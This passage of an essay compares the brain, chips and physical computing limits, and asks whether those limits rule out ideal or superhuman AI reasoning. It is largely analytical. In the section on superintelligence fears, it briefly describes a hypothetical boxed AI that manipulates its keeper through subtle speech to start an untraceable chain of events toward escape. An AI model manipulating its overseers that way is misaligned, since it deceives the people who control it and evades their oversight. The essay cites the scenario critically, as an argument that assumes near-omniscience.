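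A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* raised a further objection. Each spike that crosses a synapse releases around 10,000 molecules, which the cell must then collect again, and the commenter could not see how such a process could be anywhere near the limit. Cannell answered that the synapse also stores its own strength, adjusts it as the brain learns, and amplifies the signal, and that doing all this precisely takes many particles. The commenter replied that this still did not explain why the job needs 10,000.

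In the comments on DaemonicSigil's reply, Cannell conceded that he should say "limits for conventional computation", which is what he nearly always means. He had never claimed that the brain was close to the limit for reversible machines. His estimate is then compatible with Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky compares the brain with Landauer's minimum, while Cannell compares it with the best machine that dissipates its energy at every step. If one FLOP requires ten erasures, a perfect machine running on the brain's power could perform 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s. That is 700,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, a ratio close to Yudkowsky's figure.

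The larger gap matters in practice only if someone can build good reversible computers. Cannell doubts that anyone can, because they are sensitive to noise and he expects them to be large or slow. Wolpert thinks they save nothing if they are reused, because clearing the stored steps and the old input cancels the gain. Riedel disagrees, saying that a reversible machine can uncompute its intermediate results, which in most interesting computations take up far more memory than the input and the answer.

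Cannell also uses energy to explain why the brain is slow. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, a million times slower than a chip's clock. He estimates that a brain-like machine running at 1,000 cycles a second would need about 10 watts, and that one running a million times faster would need 10 million watts. The brain spreads its energy over a huge memory that works slowly.

### The room left in present chips

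NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and uses up to 700 watts, which works out to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. Its raw speed matches Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain, but it uses 35 times as much power.

Less precise arithmetic needs less energy. Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, list the same chip at 3.96 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, a speed it reaches only when it can skip many multiplications by zero. That is 5.7 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, or about 1.1 million eV for each one. They estimate that the brain uses 180,000 eV each time a spike crosses a synapse, so the chip needs about six times as much energy per step, if one such event does the work of one FLOP. (Their own slides put the ratio at about eight, from a higher energy for the chip that does not match the power and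 speed they list.)

An 8-bit operation takes in two numbers and returns one, so it loses at least eight bits. If we round this up to ten, Landauer's principle allows at most 3.5 × 10^19 low-precision FLOP per joule at room temperature. The H100 performs about six million times fewer per joule.

Newer chips are closer to Landauer's minimum. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the most efficient chip in October 2024, Meta's MTIA, could perform 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP per joule on 16-bit numbers. If efficiency has kept rising by 40% a year, the best chips of late 2026 are about three times as efficient as the H100, and the gap to Landauer's minimum is a factor of about two million.

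Conventional chips will stop improving long before they close that gap. Ho and colleagues, who worked with the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated where they will stop by adding up the two main ways a chip loses energy:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²).

One estimate of the energy efficiency of the best possible chip for 4-bit numbers assumes 30 to 3,000 switches per floating-point operation (FLOP), with at least one wire charged for each switch. It also assumes an average wire length of 12.5 to 190 nanometres and a voltage of 0.1 to 0.6 volts. With a middle value for every quantity, transistors and wires each lose about 5 × 10^-17 joules per FLOP, so the chip performs about 10^16 FLOP per joule. Drawing values at random from the full ranges gives a typical result of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per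 joule, and the true limit could easily be five times higher or lower.

After adjusting for precision, this limit is about 200 times the H100's energy efficiency. In their summary, Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency could still improve by 50 to 1,000 times. They also calculate that, at the limit, a year of the world's energy could power a training run of about 10^35 FLOP, ten billion times as much as OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

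Frank and Edwards are more pessimistic and think conventional chips are only about a factor of ten from their limit. They look mainly at the energy of a single logic signal, which cannot shrink much further before thermal noise causes errors. Ho and colleagues also allow for simpler circuits and shorter wires. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit FLOP it performs per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 5,000, so there is room to simplify. Past gains suggest that design matters as much as components. Frank and Edwards compare the world's leading supercomputers of 1997 and 2022. The later machine was about 40,000 times more efficient, and better components and better design each contributed a factor of about 200.

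Both estimates leave out chips that recover their energy. Frank and Edwards's preliminary calculations suggest that such chips could be up to 400 times more efficient than conventional ones at low power. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates the total room for improvement at about two orders of magnitude with present technology and six if chips approach Landauer's minimum. Reversible computing could allow further gains.

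| System | FLOP per joule | Precision |
|---|---:|---|
| H100 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 16-bit |
| H100, skipping zeros | 5.7 × 10^12 | 8-bit |
| Human brain, from Carlsmith's estimates | 5 × 10^13 (range 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15) | Undefined |
| Best possible conventional chip | 4.7 × 10^15 | 4-bit |
| Landauer's minimum with ten erasures per FLOP | 3.5 × 10^19 | About 8-bit |

Whether Cannell is right depends on how much the brain computes, which is still uncertain. On Carlsmith's central estimate, the best conventional chip would be about 90 times as efficient as a brain, so the brain would be further from the conventional limit than Cannell thinks. At the top of Carlsmith's range the two would be equally efficient, and at the bottom the chip would be nearly 10,000 times as efficient.

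### One kilogram of brain

A brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms, so a kilogram of it is equivalent to about 7 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Lloyd's ultimate laptop performs 5.4 × 10^50 elementary operations per second. One FLOP takes roughly 1,000 such operations, a ratio that suits an ordinary 8-bit multiplier. The kilogram of brain is then equivalent to about 7 × 10^17 operations per second, which makes the laptop about 10^33 times faster.

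The laptop also draws on all the energy in its mass, while the Landauer ceiling is based only on the energy a brain uses each second. The mass of a brain is equivalent to 1.4 × 10^17 joules, enough to supply 20 watts for about 200 million years.

Lloyd's computer made of intact atoms is a fairer comparison, because a brain is made of them too. It performs 10^40 operations per second per kilogram, about 10^22 times as many as the brain. If each synapse stores about five bits, a brain holds between 5 × 10^14 and 5 × 10^15 bits, and the gap in memory is smaller than the gap in speed: a litre of the ultimate laptop holds roughly 10^16 times as much as a litre of brain.

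Within Carlsmith's range, the speed comparisons could shift by two orders of magnitude in either direction. That hardly matters for gaps of 10^22 or 10^33, but it is as large as the gap between the brain and the best conventional chip.

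## What ideal rationality would cost on the largest possible computer

If one FLOP counts as a single operation, a kilogram of matter at the limits of physics could perform about 10^36 times as many operations per second as a kilogram of brain. (At 1,000 operations per FLOP, the ratio is 10^33.) An agent that used the larger advantage to examine every continuation of a chess game would see only about 23 moves further, counting each player's moves separately. Examining every possibility usually takes exponentially more computation as a problem grows, so even a huge increase in computing power allows only slightly larger problems to be solved this way. Planning, keeping beliefs consistent and learning from evidence all seem to call for this kind of exhaustive search, although methods that need less computation often give the same answer.

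### Looking ahead

Suppose an agent has b options at every step. There are then b^d possible sequences of d steps. If the agent can perform N operations and examines one sequence per operation, it can look ahead d steps, where

b^d = N, which gives d = log N / log b.

A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so looking n half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one player) means examining about 35^n positions. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a human brain does the equivalent of roughly 10^24 FLOP in a lifetime. Counting each FLOP as one operation, and assuming one operation per position, a lifetime of thought about a single move would reach about 15 half-moves. The observable universe could have performed about 10^120 operations so far, which is 10^96 times as many but enough for only about 78 half-moves, or five times the depth.

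The table gives the number of complete steps that different budgets would cover.

| Budget | 2 options per step | 35 options per step | 1,000 options per step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human lifetime, 10^24 | 79 | 15 | 8 |
| Sunlight on Earth for 5 billion years, 10^55 | 182 | 35 | 18 |
| Earth-mass computer for 10 billion years, 10^93 | 308 | 60 | 31 |
| Observable universe so far, 10^120 | 398 | 77 | 40 |

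Uncertainty about the physics hardly changes these results. If examining a sequence takes 1,000 operations instead of one, the chess search is two half-moves shallower. A reversible machine with very few errors might reach 10^130 operations, which would make the search about six half-moves deeper.

Exhaustive search deepens slowly even when computing power grows quickly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.5 a year, and spending on hardware by a factor of 2.5 a year over the last decade. Together these multiply the available computing power by 3.75 each year, which lets an exhaustive chess search look one half-move further ahead every 2.7 years.

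An ideal agent has to look ahead because the best next step can depend on what it makes possible later. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which sets out the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theory of an ideal learning agent, includes a small example that we can restate with two buttons. Each button has a fixed penalty of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely. The agent presses one button and receives a penalty of 2. The other button's penalty is 2.5 on average, so an agent that minimises only its next penalty will press the first button forever. But trying the other button has a one-in-four chance of revealing a penalty of 1, and the agent can use whichever button is better from then on. The trial adds 0.5 to the penalty on average, but each later press then averages 1.75 instead of 2, so the trial is worthwhile if more than three presses remain, including the trial itself.

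Bremermann used numbers like these in 1962 to argue that faster machines would not solve the hard problems of AI. He cited an estimate by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that chess allows about 10^120 sequences of moves. Examining them all would take about 10^27 times as much computation as a computer with the mass of the Earth could do in ten billion years. His other examples were a set of 300 yes-or-no variables, whose best setting must be found among 2^300 (about 10^90) combinations, and a 100 × 100 grid of black or white cells, which can form about 10^3,010 patterns.

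Bremermann's Earth-sized computer could process 2 × 10^90 bits, one for each combination of the 300 variables, in about 50 million years, so he was wrong that the task would exceed his limits even at one bit per combination. It exceeds the computer's ten-billion-year limit only if each combination takes about 200 bits of processing or more, which is plausible because a combination has 300 variables to read. The grid example is clearer, because 10^120 operations could not cover even the patterns on a 20 × 20 grid.

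The chess example overstates the computation that perfect play requires, because many sequences of moves lead to the same position and a perfect player needs to know only the value of each position. Each of the 64 squares is either empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so there are at most 13^64, or about 2 × 10^71, arrangements. Recording whose turn it is and which special moves are still allowed multiplies this by less than 1,000. Leaving aside the rules that end long games as draws, a computer could work backwards from finished games and store the result for every position. This would take far more memory than the Earth could provide but would fit within the 10^90 bits and 10^120 operations of the observable universe, so physical limits do not rule out perfect chess, even though they rule out listing every chess game.

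### Keeping beliefs consistent

A set of beliefs is consistent if they could all be true together. Suppose someone believes that Ann has the key, that anyone with the key can open the safe, that anyone who can open the safe is a suspect, and that Ann is not a suspect. These beliefs involve three propositions: that Ann has the key, that she can open the safe, and that she is a suspect. Each may be true or false, which gives eight cases. A truth table lists all eight, and in each row at least one of the four beliefs is false, so the beliefs are inconsistent.

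A truth table for n propositions has 2^n rows. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, imagined an ideal computer that checks one row in the time light takes to cross a proton. He calculated that it could not finish the table for 138 independent propositions in the history of the universe. He was arguing against a principle, associated with W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, that interpreting other people requires treating them as perfectly consistent apart from correctable confusions.

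Cherniak's conclusion holds up, although some of his figures need correcting. The printed cycle time is nearly ten times the actual time light takes to cross a proton, about 3.3 × 10^-24 seconds, but the calculation uses approximately the right rate. Cherniak also took the universe to be 20 billion years old, which gives the computer time to check 1.8 × 10^41 truth-table rows, fewer than the 3.5 × 10^41 needed for 138 propositions. With the current estimate of 13.8 billion years, it could check 1.3 × 10^41 rows, enough for 136 propositions but not 137.

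Cherniak's computer checks one row at a time. If all the matter in the observable universe computed in parallel, 10^120 operations would raise the limit to 398 propositions. Cherniak roughly estimated that a person stores far more, about three million items, including 100,000 pieces of general knowledge and two million personal memories. A truth table for 100,000 independent facts would have about 10^30,103 rows.

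An agent with degrees of belief may need even more memory. If its evidence can connect any propositions in any way, it needs a separate credence for each combination of truth values. Even at one bit per credence, 10^90 bits would cover at most 298 propositions. Planning is similarly limited, since 10^120 multiplications would let the driver compare every route in every state of the bridges for at most 199 rivers.

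These examples use only propositions joined by words such as "and", "or" and "if". Adding "all" and "some" gives first-order logic, which is needed for statements such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it follows from given premises. A machine that lists all possible proofs will eventually find one if the sentence follows. If the sentence does not follow, the machine may search forever without establishing this. Cherniak points out that standard models of rationality require an agent to do what no algorithm can.

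How far a finite agent falls short of ideal rationality also depends on what counts as a belief. Dantas distinguishes a reasoner with no limits on memory or speed from one that believes everything that follows from its beliefs, and argues that under some definitions of belief, a finite reasoner could be the second kind. This might be possible if believing something only requires being able to work it out when asked. But to use such a belief in deciding how to act, the agent still has to do the computation, and it may have to act before it finishes.

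### Learning from evidence

An ideal agent also needs a starting credence in every hypothesis it might consider. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, proposed treating hypotheses as computer programs and favouring short ones. Programs are strings of bits, and a program of length l gets a weight of 2^-l. The starting probability of some data x is then

P(x) = sum of 2^-l over all programs whose output begins with x.

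To predict the next bit, the agent takes the programs that fit the data so far and compares the total weight of those that continue with 0 to the total weight of those that continue with 1. If the data are 010101010101, a short program that keeps alternating outweighs the longer ones that break the pattern. Özkural (2015) explains in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* that the method appeals to theorists because, if some program can calculate the true probabilities, the total expected error stays below a fixed amount however long the data run. That amount depends on the length of the shortest such program.

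No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because some programs run forever without producing the next bit, and no algorithm can identify all of them. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, has the same problem. It uses Solomonoff's weights to plan, choosing the actions with the highest expected reward over all the programs that might describe its surroundings.

AIXI is an extreme case of an agent whose results depend on assuming unlimited computing. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes how such an agent would handle the travelling-salesman problem, which Simon used as an example of a task beyond the capacity of computers. If the agent knows all the distances, it searches every tour internally and gives the shortest one at once. The paper calls this solution unacceptable in terms of performance because it provides no way to do the search in a reasonable time.

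Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run, called AIXItl. As *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* explains, it runs every program of up to l bits for up to t steps at each decision, then follows the program whose output promises the most reward. There are about 2^l such programs, so each decision takes about

t × 2^l steps.

Even if every program needed only one step, 10^120 operations would be enough to run all programs only up to a length of 398 bits. That is about 50 characters of text, less than a line of ordinary code, and a single decision would use all the operations. If each program ran for 10^15 steps, the limit would fall to 348 bits.

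Before AIXItl considers a program, it must also find a proof of at most p bits that the program does not overestimate how well it will do. Searching for these proofs takes on the order of p² × 2^p steps before the first decision. Ignoring constant factors, 10^120 operations would be enough for proofs of up to about 381 bits, which is too short to prove anything interesting about a program.

Özkural reached nearly the same limit for Solomonoff's method. A learner that doesn't know which program is right can divide its time among programs by weight, giving a program of l bits a 2^-l share. Running that program for t steps then takes about t × 2^l steps in total. With 10^120 operations, this search is guaranteed to find the source of the data only if it can be described in about 398 bits or fewer. He noted that the basic laws of physics might be that simple.

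Learning in stages greatly reduces the number of programs a learner must try. If a theory takes 1,000 bits to describe, searching for it all at once requires trying 2^1,000, or about 10^301, programs. If the learner can find it as ten ideas of 100 bits each, and can tell when each idea is right, it needs to try only 10 × 2^100, or about 10^31. Özkural concludes that building on what one already knows is remarkably important. His limit applies to an agent that starts with no relevant knowledge, unlike a scientist or a trained AI model.

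### A problem that is provably too large

These calculations show that exhaustive search requires too much computation, but a cleverer method might still do the same job. For at least one finite problem in logic, mathematicians have proved that every method would require too much computation on a conventional computer. Larry Stockmeyer included the result in his 1974 doctoral thesis, and he and Meyer published it in 2002 in the journal article *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem*.

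One formal language has sentences about whole numbers and finite sets of them, such as "for every number x there is a finite set that contains x". An algorithm can determine whether any sentence in this language is true. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that a circuit that does this correctly for every sentence of up to 610 symbols must have more than 10^125 gates. If each gate were as small as a proton, the circuit would not fit in the known universe.

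The proof relies on there being far more ways to assign a yes or no to every string of m bits than there are circuits with 2^k gates, as long as k is slightly smaller than m. So there must be an assignment that no circuit of that size can compute. A sentence of only a few hundred symbols in the logic can describe the first such assignment in a fixed ordering and state that it gives "yes" for a particular string. A circuit that could decide whether each of these sentences is true could therefore compute the assignment, with a little extra work to write out each sentence. Since small circuits can't compute the assignment, the circuit that decides the sentences must be enormous.

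A computer could reuse gates and so need fewer of them, but it would still have to perform about as many operations. The minimum number of gates grows roughly tenfold with each extra symbol, so sentences of 700 symbols would require about 10^215 gates. Even a circuit that uses random numbers and only has to be right with a probability of at least two-thirds needs more than 10^125 gates for sentences of 614 symbols. Stockmeyer and Meyer had no comparable figure for quantum computers, but they expected that a similar result could be proved, perhaps for sentences with thousands of symbols.

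The theorem applies to circuits that get every sentence right, and the hard sentences may be very rare. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved only that a circuit with fewer than 10^124 gates must get more than 10^121 sentences wrong. There are about 10^1,098 strings of 610 symbols, so the proven errors could be a negligible share. A logically omniscient agent would have to get all the hard sentences right, but an agent could run for a long time without encountering one.

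### Cheaper ways to the same answer

The computer scientists Richard Lipton and Ken Regan replied to Bremermann in *transcomputational problems*. They admired his insight that some problems are too big for brute force but pointed out several ways around his limit.

A better algorithm can greatly reduce the computation a problem requires. Checking whether a 300-digit number is prime by trying every possible divisor up to its square root could take 10^150 divisions, but modern tests need so few steps that an ordinary computer can run them. Lipton and Regan retell Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's story about his first program, which was meant to find a route by which a knight visits every square of a chessboard. Before running it, he realised that trying every move would take about 10^25 years, and he learned that good hardware needs good algorithms.

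An agent can also accept an approximate answer. If it needs a short route through many cities, for example, it can often settle for one slightly longer than the best. This can go wrong, as it did in experiments where Bremermann tried to improve solutions by changing one variable at a time and keeping the changes that helped. Suppose two switches are worth 1/2 when both are off, 0 when only one is on, and 1 when both are on. Starting with both off, any single change makes things worse, so the search stops at 1/2 and never reaches 1.

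Special structure can also make a problem much easier. Bremermann tested his method on linear programming, which means minimizing a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums. By combining solutions from different starting points, he got close to the answer with four variables, but the search stalled with eight. He knew that the simplex method could already solve such problems by exploiting their geometry.

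The beliefs about Ann's key have useful structure too. Each is a simple fact, a denial or a rule with one conclusion. Anyone can find the contradiction by following the rules: Ann has the key, so she can open the safe, so she is a suspect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, an algorithm can always settle in polynomial time whether beliefs like these are consistent, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A computer could therefore check such rules far beyond the truth table's limit of 398 propositions.

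Without such structure, checking consistency is one of a large group of problems called NP-complete, which also includes a version of the travelling-salesman problem. A proposed solution to any of them is easy to check, and a polynomial method for one would give a polynomial method for all. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

Even a method that still takes exponential time could let an agent check far more propositions for consistency. The exponential time hypothesis is the conjecture that the steps needed to solve a standard form of the consistency problem grow exponentially with the number of propositions. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of it. A refutation would mean that for any fraction δ, however small, some algorithm could check n propositions in about 2^(δn) steps. If δ were 1/100 and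 overheads were ignored, 10^120 operations would cover almost 40,000 propositions instead of 398.

Lipton and Regan also suggest that the hardest cases may never come up, because producing a very hard problem might itself take an enormous amount of computing. Stockmeyer's theorem does not rule out a small program that correctly judges every sentence anyone could generate without listing all possible sentences, but nobody knows whether such a program exists.

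### What quantum search adds

Lipton and Regan noted that Bremermann had not considered quantum computers. In 1996 Lov Grover, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, showed that a quantum computer can find one right answer among N possibilities in about √N steps. The computer starts in a combination of all the possibilities, each with an amplitude of 1/√N. The probability of getting an answer is the square of its amplitude. Each step raises the right answer's amplitude by about 2/√N, so after roughly √N steps it is close to 1. An ordinary search that guesses at random has a 1/N chance of success with each guess.

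Charles Bennett and three co-authors later proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better if the only way to learn about a possibility is to test it. With N steps, a quantum computer can therefore search about N² possibilities. Because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with depth, this at most doubles how far an agent can look ahead:

d = log N² / log b = 2 log N / log b.

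With 10^120 steps, the search would cover about 155 choices with 35 options each, or about 797 yes-or-no variables. The 100 × 100 grid would still require about 10^1,505 steps.

In practice the gain would be smaller, because a very large computer has to work in parallel. If P quantum computers divide N possibilities equally, each needs √(N/P) steps, and together they perform √(N × P). A trillion machines would therefore need a million times as many operations in total as one machine working alone. Quantum computers can do much better on some problems, such as factoring large numbers, but only by exploiting the special structure of those problems.

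### Which demands physics rules out

Some parts of ideal rationality are impossible for any computer, however much energy and time it has. Church's theorem shows that no algorithm can settle every question of first-order logic, and Solomonoff's method and AIXI are uncomputable. A finite agent also cannot finish an infinite task, such as computing every digit of π.

Physics rules out a finite task only if even the most efficient method needs more operations than the budget allows. Stockmeyer and Meyer's problem meets this test for conventional computers. So does choosing the best of 2^n plans when the agent can learn a plan's value only by trying it. The agent has to test every plan, because the last one could be the best, so plans made up of 399 yes-or-no choices require more than 10^120 tests. A quantum computer would need that many tests at about 800 choices.

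An agent would have trouble even representing preferences that followed no pattern. In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed by a counting argument that some ways of assigning a yes or no to every string of n bits need a circuit of about 2^n/n gates. For 410 bits, that is more than 10^120 gates. Real preferences are much simpler. The driver, for example, cares mainly about when she arrives, which she can calculate from her route.

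For most other planning and reasoning, nobody has shown that physical limits rule out ideal rationality. When an agent knows the rules that determine a plan's outcome, finding the best plan is often NP-complete or harder. The known methods can take exponential time in the worst cases, but no proof rules out a fast method for the NP-complete problems. The same is true of checking whether ordinary beliefs are consistent.

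Some forms of consistency take little memory and computation but can make an agent's credences less accurate. The driver could treat her ten bridges as independent and store only ten credences, and no bets on single bridges could then expose her to a sure loss. But if a storm tends to close several bridges at once, she would be leaving out what she knows about the weather. To use that knowledge, she needs to keep track of how the closures depend on one another, which takes more memory and computation.

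## Whether an agent far from ideal can still be far above humans

Some people conclude from the limits on reasoning that nobody needs to fear superhuman AI. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, reports a blunt version of this argument, which is that nothing physical can be infinite, including intelligence, so the concerns are overblown. There is also a more careful version.

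1. Fears of superhuman AI assume a machine that reasons almost ideally.
2. No physical machine can reason almost ideally.
3. Therefore the fears are unfounded.

Russell accepts the second premise. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he considers colouring a map of a million regions with three colours so that no neighbours match. Some maps might need about 2^1,000 steps, which would take Lloyd's ultimate laptop 10^242 years. Russell thinks that deciding what to do at every moment of a life is so hard that neither people nor computers will ever come close to perfect solutions. But he rejects the first premise, because a machine could be far more capable than people and still be far from perfectly rational. People are far from it too, and Russell points out that we cannot even play the right moves in chess.

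### What the fears assume

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one of the best-known cases for alarm, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare machines with humans, not with an ideal. According to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book, being far superior on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage.

One such dimension is speed. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the supplement puts the fastest neurons at about a hundred spikes a second. Suppose the work of one spike takes 1,000 transistor steps in a row. A transistor that switches a billion times a second could then do the work of a million spikes a second, 10,000 times the neuron's rate. At that speed, a year of human thought would take 53 minutes.

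The calculation covers only how fast one step can follow another. It leaves out the hardware and power (about 10 kilowatts, if we scale up Cannell's estimates) needed to run a whole brain's worth of steps in parallel. It also omits the computing a neuron does to decide whether to fire, although Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that took well over a thousand serial steps. The calculation does not depend on the machine finding the best plan.

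Being better at one thing is not always decisive, however. In Aventine's interview *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, Russell says that chimpanzees can easily remember 20-digit numbers, which most people can't, yet people control chimpanzees. He thinks what matters is whether human intelligence is enough to control the machine's behaviour. The supplement's historical example is the Spanish conquistadors, who dominated other peoples with relatively small advantages in technology and planning. Epidemics and local allies also helped the Spanish a great deal, so the example is weak evidence about intelligence.

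Some stories about AI assume something close to omniscience. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice with the next person he meets. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow. The sceptical argument works well against this story because the AI's plan needs a long, precise forecast of human behaviour.

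### Errors that an observer cannot predict

Yudkowsky uses a much weaker standard than ideal rationality for very capable agents. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient, relative to an observer and within some domain, if the observer cannot systematically predict its errors.

For beliefs, this means the observer cannot tell which way the agent's estimates will be wrong. Even a superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But if the observer could predict that its estimate would be 10% too high, the superintelligence could presumably use the same reasoning to correct it. Arbital compares this to the prices of heavily traded shares. Those prices are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict whether they will rise or fall over the next month.

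An agent is efficient in its choices, relative to an observer, if its plan always does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best plan the observer can think of. Suppose someone predicts that a machine built to make paperclips will follow a plan that yields a million of them, and a critic thinks of a plan that yields two million. If the machine is efficient relative to the critic, either it won't follow the predicted plan or one of the two yield estimates is wrong.

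Efficiency is relative to an observer. Arbital suggests that an ordinary player should treat a modern chess program as efficient, because the player will never spot a mistake in its moves. A grandmaster with hours to think might spot one. An agent whose plans achieve 2% of the best possible result is efficient relative to an observer who can never think of a plan that achieves more than 1%. An agent could therefore be efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain and still be very far from ideal.

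Efficiency is still a demanding standard. Arbital argues that corporations do not meet it, since a company's share price often jumps when it fires a chief executive whom many investors had long considered a mistake. One commenter on the article objects that the safety problem does not require efficiency. People usually worry about systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, and the commenter sees no qualitative change when a system becomes smarter in every way. One reply is that efficiency is indeed often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs, but that it is a plausible result of enough cognitive power. Neither view makes the safety concern depend on ideal rationality.

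### The best program for a given machine

If no machine can be ideal, designers need another standard for how well a machine could do. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian rejected two candidates and proposed a third.

A "calculatively rational" program eventually returns the choice that would have been best when it started thinking. Such a chess program picks the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. "Metalevel rationality" means choosing the best combination of thinking and acting, taking into account the time and other resources that thinking uses. This runs into the difficulty Simon saw, because working out how much to think is often harder than making the original decision.

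Russell and Subramanian's solution was to compare whole programs instead of single decisions. Let M be a machine, E its environment and V(l, M, E) the value of what happens when M runs program l in E. A program l* is bounded optimal if

V(l*, M, E) ≥ V(l, M, E) for every program l that M can run.

A machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them is the best. A designer can search for it beforehand, so the machine does not have to find it while making a decision.

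Suppose a mail-sorting machine has one second to read each address. One of its two programs takes 0.2 seconds and reads 80% of addresses correctly, and the other takes two seconds and reads 99% correctly. The accurate program misses every deadline, so the quick one is bounded optimal. A machine ten times as fast can run the accurate program in time and sort 99% of the letters correctly. Both machines do as well as their hardware allows, but the faster one makes a twentieth as many mistakes. A third machine, a million times faster still, could raise accuracy by at most one percentage point.

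Bounded optimality is a fairer standard than ideal rationality for comparing agents, but real agents may not meet it. Finding the best program for a large machine could itself require an enormous search, so both people and present AI systems may fall well short of what their hardware allows.

More reasoning power can even worsen results when agents interact. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they play a fixed number of rounds and have unlimited reasoning, the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player gains by abandoning alone) is to defect. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a simple machine with a limited number of internal states.

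### Nearly the best result by a much cheaper method

An agent whose reasoning is extremely far from ideal can still get results very close to the ideal. A tour of n cities can take (n − 1)!/2 different routes. For 1,904,711 cities, that number has more than 11 million digits, so 10^120 operations could examine only a negligible share of them. Yet according to the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by 2007 a known tour of that many cities was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, so an ideal agent would save less than 500 metres on every 1,000 kilometres. The essay adds that problems with up to 85,900 cities have been solved exactly, which nobody could have done by listing every route.

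Sceptics can argue from this closeness without mentioning ideal reasoners. In this argument, people and machines face the same hard problems, and a machine with far more computing power can solve only slightly larger ones. It would therefore gain only slightly greater rewards and make little difference in the long run. *Complexity no Bar to AI* assembles this argument from articles by the technologists Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold, and disputes almost every step.

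The essay's first reply, like Lipton and Regan's to Bremermann, is that agents can often do without exact answers to the hardest cases. They can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that sees poorly can still find its way using barcodes on the floor. Myhrvold expected a certain kind of hardness to protect human mathematicians, but chess and Go are hard in the same sense, and he named both as games that machines had mastered. The essay also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that to defeat humanity, robots would only need imperfect rules of thumb that were better than ours, not quick solutions to every hard problem.

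A slightly better answer can also bring a much greater reward. If a plan has 1,000 steps that must all succeed, an agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes the plan 37% of the time. At 99.99% per step, it completes the plan 90% of the time. Small advantages also add up in contests. If two rivals play independent rounds until one is 100 wins ahead, a player with a 51% chance of winning each round has a 98% chance of reaching that lead first.

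In many other tasks, a small advantage matters little. Shortening a delivery route by the last possible 0.05% saves only a little fuel. So the sceptical argument fails as a general rule but may hold for particular tasks. Whether a small advantage matters depends on how often it repeats and whether the winner takes everything.

### The argument that the ceilings are irrelevant

The opposite argument starts from the distance between people and the physical limits.

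1. The ceilings are 33 to 36 orders of magnitude above the human brain, depending on how many operations a FLOP takes.
2. More computation brings proportionally better results.
3. Therefore machines could surpass people almost without limit, and the ceilings do not matter.

People who make this argument rarely state its second premise, which is false as a general claim. For example, a chess player that searches exhaustively can look only about 23 moves further ahead with 10^36 times as much computing power.

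Russell makes a more modest claim. He sees no chance that physical limits will prevent "real AI", provided that someone develops the right software. This can be true even if results do not keep pace with computation, as long as machines can do what brains do, and perhaps somewhat more, with far less computing than the limits allow.

The condition about software is important because, as Russell writes in *Human Compatible*, a faster computer running a badly designed algorithm just gives the wrong answer sooner. In 2019 he thought that software was holding AI back, and that faster machines had helped mainly by shortening experiments, which sped up research. He still thought hardware mattered. In the Aventine interview he says that from about 2010, neural networks for recognising images took weeks to train but showed enough promise to justify investment in faster chips.

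Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses a thought experiment to separate speed from intelligence. If an agent and its surroundings both run twice as fast, their interaction doesn't change. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation, but from its own point of view new information arrives more slowly. If only the surroundings speed up, the agent gets more information for each decision but has less time to think about it. Better decisions need both information and time to think, and Hutter suspects that an agent can do only so much with a fixed amount of information, however long it thinks.

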